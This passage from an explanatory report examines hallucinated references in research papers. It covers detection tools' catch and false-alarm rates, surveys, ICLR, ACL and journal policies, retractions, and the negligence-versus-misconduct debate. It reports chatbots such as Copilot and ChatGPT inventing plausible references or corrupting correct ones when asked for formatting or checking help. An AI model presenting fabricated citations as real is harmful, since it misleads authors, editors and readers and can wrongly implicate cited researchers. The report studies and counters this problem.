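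They measured the share of faulty references that a checker catches, D, and the share of real references that it wrongly flags, F. An editor also needs to know how many of the flags are right, which depends on the share of faulty references in the manuscripts, h:

share of flags that are right = hD / (hD + (1 − h)F)

If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, would catch 18 of them but also flag 151 of the 980 real ones. Only 18 of its 169 flags, or 11 per cent, would be right. The last two columns below apply the formula to a rate of 2 per cent, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, and to 0.27 per cent, which Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central.

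| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Flags right if 2% are faulty | Flags right if 0.27% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 0.3% |
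| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 7% |

The last two rows are probably too favourable, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. The last column is somewhat too pessimistic, because *HALLMARK* also counts some real works with wrong details as faulty, and those are more common than invented works. Most flags would still be false alarms at either rate.

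Access to databases led GPT-5.1 to catch more faulty references, but also to flag more real ones. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Suppose three databases each lack a tenth of all real papers, chosen independently at random. A checker that flags anything missing from at least one database will flag 27 per cent of real papers, while one that flags only papers missing from all three will flag 0.1 per cent. In practice, a small regional journal missing from one database is often missing from the others too, so the second rule still flags real papers from such journals.

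GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76 per cent of real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it could not have learned about in training. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, tested five freely available tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked all 104 by hand and found problems in 33.

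| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged real references about as often as problem ones, so its flags were no better than chance. Its developer built it for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain the result. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking could change with other papers.

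CiteVerifier raised far fewer false alarms, about one in 1,200 references after the researchers removed extraction errors. Its task is easier because it checks only whether a title exists anywhere, including on the open web. A tool that also compares authors, venues and years will catch more invented details but also flag more harmless slips and incomplete database records.

Authors can tolerate many more false alarms than editors can. If a tool wrongly flags half of a 40-entry list, the author has to check 20 references, and she should already have the papers. At that rate, a conference with 20,000 submissions would have to check about 400,000 references.

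### What people do without tools

*GhostCite* reports a survey in which 41.5 per cent of authors admitted pasting references unchecked and 76.7 per cent of reviewers did not check them thoroughly, but the sample was small. The team recruited volunteers through social media and emailed 300 authors and reviewers from the conferences it had audited. It received 97 responses and excluded three that were internally inconsistent. Only 30 of the remaining 94 respondents answered as reviewers.

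With sampling error alone, the figure for authors could be between about 32 and 52 per cent, and the figure for reviewers between 59 and 88 per cent. Respondents probably also overstated how careful they are, since 86.7 per cent said in answer to another question that they verified references.

Of the surveyed researchers who used AI tools, 41.3 per cent said they came across invented references often or very often. Among all respondents, 91.5 per cent considered authors chiefly responsible for accuracy, and only 3.2 per cent named reviewers. If reviewers assume that authors have checked their references, and many authors have not, those references go unchecked. Seventy per cent of respondents strongly supported automatic checks when authors submit a paper.

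### Conference and journal rules

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, introduced such checks for its 2026 meeting. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model and were ultimately responsible for its output (ICLR, 2025). The conference treats hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without completing the review (desk rejection).

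GPTZero had scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions and published invented references that it found in 50 of them. Some of these papers had average review scores of 8 out of 10, so they would probably have been accepted. According to Naddaf and Quill, the company then screened more than 700,000 references for the conference and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged reference.

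In a retrospective, ICLR (2026) acknowledges that its screening system had "a significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, the system flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, checked the flags first, and the programme chairs then rechecked all of them. At least three people examined each affected paper, and rejected authors could appeal.

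The chairs declined to tell *Nature* how many papers they rejected for this reason. They desk-rejected 779 submissions in total, so at least about 200 of the flagged manuscripts must have been cleared or withdrawn.

The organisers of the 2026 ACL conference rejected more than 100 accepted papers. They checked references later, after authors had sent in the final versions. The papers were no longer anonymous, so the organisers could run them through an automated system. ACL applied its rule whether a person or a model had made up the reference. It later decided that the affected authors could not just correct their reference lists and had to resubmit through the normal process.

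arXiv's one-year ban punishes the author as well as the paper. Zhao and colleagues' data are too old to show whether it has deterred anyone.

Journal publishers have mostly left the penalty to editors' judgement. Sage and Taylor & Francis told *Nature* that they might reject a manuscript with a hallucinated reference, or ask for changes if the error did not affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Springer Nature said it withdraws such submissions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal for Taylor & Francis, rejects them and bars the authors from resubmitting the work. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. She found these by manually checking unusual matches from plagiarism software.

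Other publishers screen manuscripts automatically. Frontiers flags possible reference problems, including citations of irrelevant or retracted work, in about 5 per cent of submissions, though not all the flags are justified. IOP Publishing checks submissions to all the journals it owns with a tool from Grounded AI, the company that worked with *Nature* on its analysis. 李 and 梅 report that, according to a spokesperson, the *Science* journals use automated tools and had found no fake references in their published papers. In May 2026 PLOS was still exploring its options, according to Price.

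The only figure for the effect of publishers' checks comes from Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive. He told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. The evidence is weak, because his company sells the tool and the flags include false alarms. Journals also reject many poor manuscripts for other reasons, so the invented references in those manuscripts aren't published either. These rejections would reconcile Shockman's figure with Zhao and colleagues' estimate that about 85 per cent of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remain in the version a journal publishes.

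### Corrections after publication

林 reports that 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit had been neither corrected nor retracted, so publishers had acted on only about 45. Topaz's team checked for corrections in February 2026, three months before the audit came out, so the figure shows how seldom publishers had found and dealt with such references themselves, not how they responded afterwards. Many of the papers were also recent, and a retraction can take most of a year.

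A journal can act quickly when somebody identifies a false reference. In January 2026, Guillaume Cabanac reported the false citation of his work in the *International Dental Journal* on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The journal corrected the article in March to cite the preprint he had written. A co-author said that the authors had verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but that a corrupted one was included by mistake during drafting.

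Topaz's team recommends checking references before peer review and screening papers already published. It also wants indexing services to attach a warning to a false reference wherever it appears, so that an author who finds the reference in another paper's list sees the warning too. A correction to the original article does not reach authors who copied the reference before the correction or found it through a search engine.

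Corrections don't usually reach the people named in the false reference. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* took the unusual step of writing to Professor Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

### How an honest author can be caught

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026, nine months after publishing it. Its authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to format references from PubMed numbers.

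This request is risky even though the authors have already chosen the papers and want only clerical help, because a PubMed number contains no information about the article's title or authors. A model that doesn't look the number up has to recall the article from its training or make one up, and it formats an invented reference as neatly as a real one. PubMed can produce the correct reference from the number. Comparing each finished entry with its PubMed record would also have exposed the error.

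The retraction is limited evidence of how journals treat this mistake. The article also broke the journal's rules by using a figure made with an AI tool, and the only account of how the references went wrong comes from the authors.

Another author told Retraction Watch, in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, that he had asked ChatGPT to make sure his references contained no mistakes, and that it had caused problems instead. Topaz found with his own commentary that even a careful check can miss a faulty entry. An author who uses a chatbot therefore needs to check the reference list after the last edit, including entries that were correct in an earlier draft.

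### Negligence or misconduct

Howard Bauchner, one of the two former editors who want journals to retract every affected paper, also considers making up references misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Price that her organisation does not automatically classify it as misconduct. She said misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution, not the journal, has to judge.

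Most authors caught with one invented reference probably did not know about it, so the dispute is largely about how to treat carelessness. US federal rules exclude honest error from research misconduct but include reckless acts. A commenter on Price's article argued that failing to confirm that one's sources exist borders on recklessness. This argument is strong against an author who asks a chatbot for sources and cites them without looking them up, since the risk is well known. It is weaker against someone who asked only for help with formatting, and weaker still against Topaz, who did check.

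Resnik and Hosseini would call an invented reference misconduct where references serve as data, as they can in reviews and studies of citation patterns. In other cases, Hosseini would still require a public correction. Topaz similarly told Price that journals should retract a paper if invented references are central to its conclusions, as in the paper where 18 of 30 references were invented, but that a correction may be more proportionate for one or two incidental ones.

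ICLR and ACL hold authors responsible for any error in their references, whatever its cause, so they don't have to determine intent. This rule is easier to apply to thousands of papers, and rejection is a milder penalty than a finding of misconduct. But an author who made one formatting mistake gets the same treatment as one who had a chatbot write the paper.

Strict penalties are fair only if the reference is false, and authors who cite poorly indexed works are most at risk of being wrongly accused. *Nature*'s reporters manually checked the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool ranked most suspicious. In 22, the suspect references led to real works. In another 13, the reporters could not decide, partly because some references were to regional journals in languages other than English. A historian who relies on such journals could face false alarms in every paper she submits, while a machine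 learning researcher whose sources are all in the main databases might never face one.

Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) describes allegations that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, contained hallucinated references. She denied that any were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

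Editors could reduce the risk by asking the author for a copy of the cited work, or at least its first page, before deciding. An author who has read an obscure article can usually supply this, but one who took the reference from a chatbot cannot. Asking for a corrected reference is a much weaker test, because a careless author can replace an invented source with a real one that doesn't support the claim.
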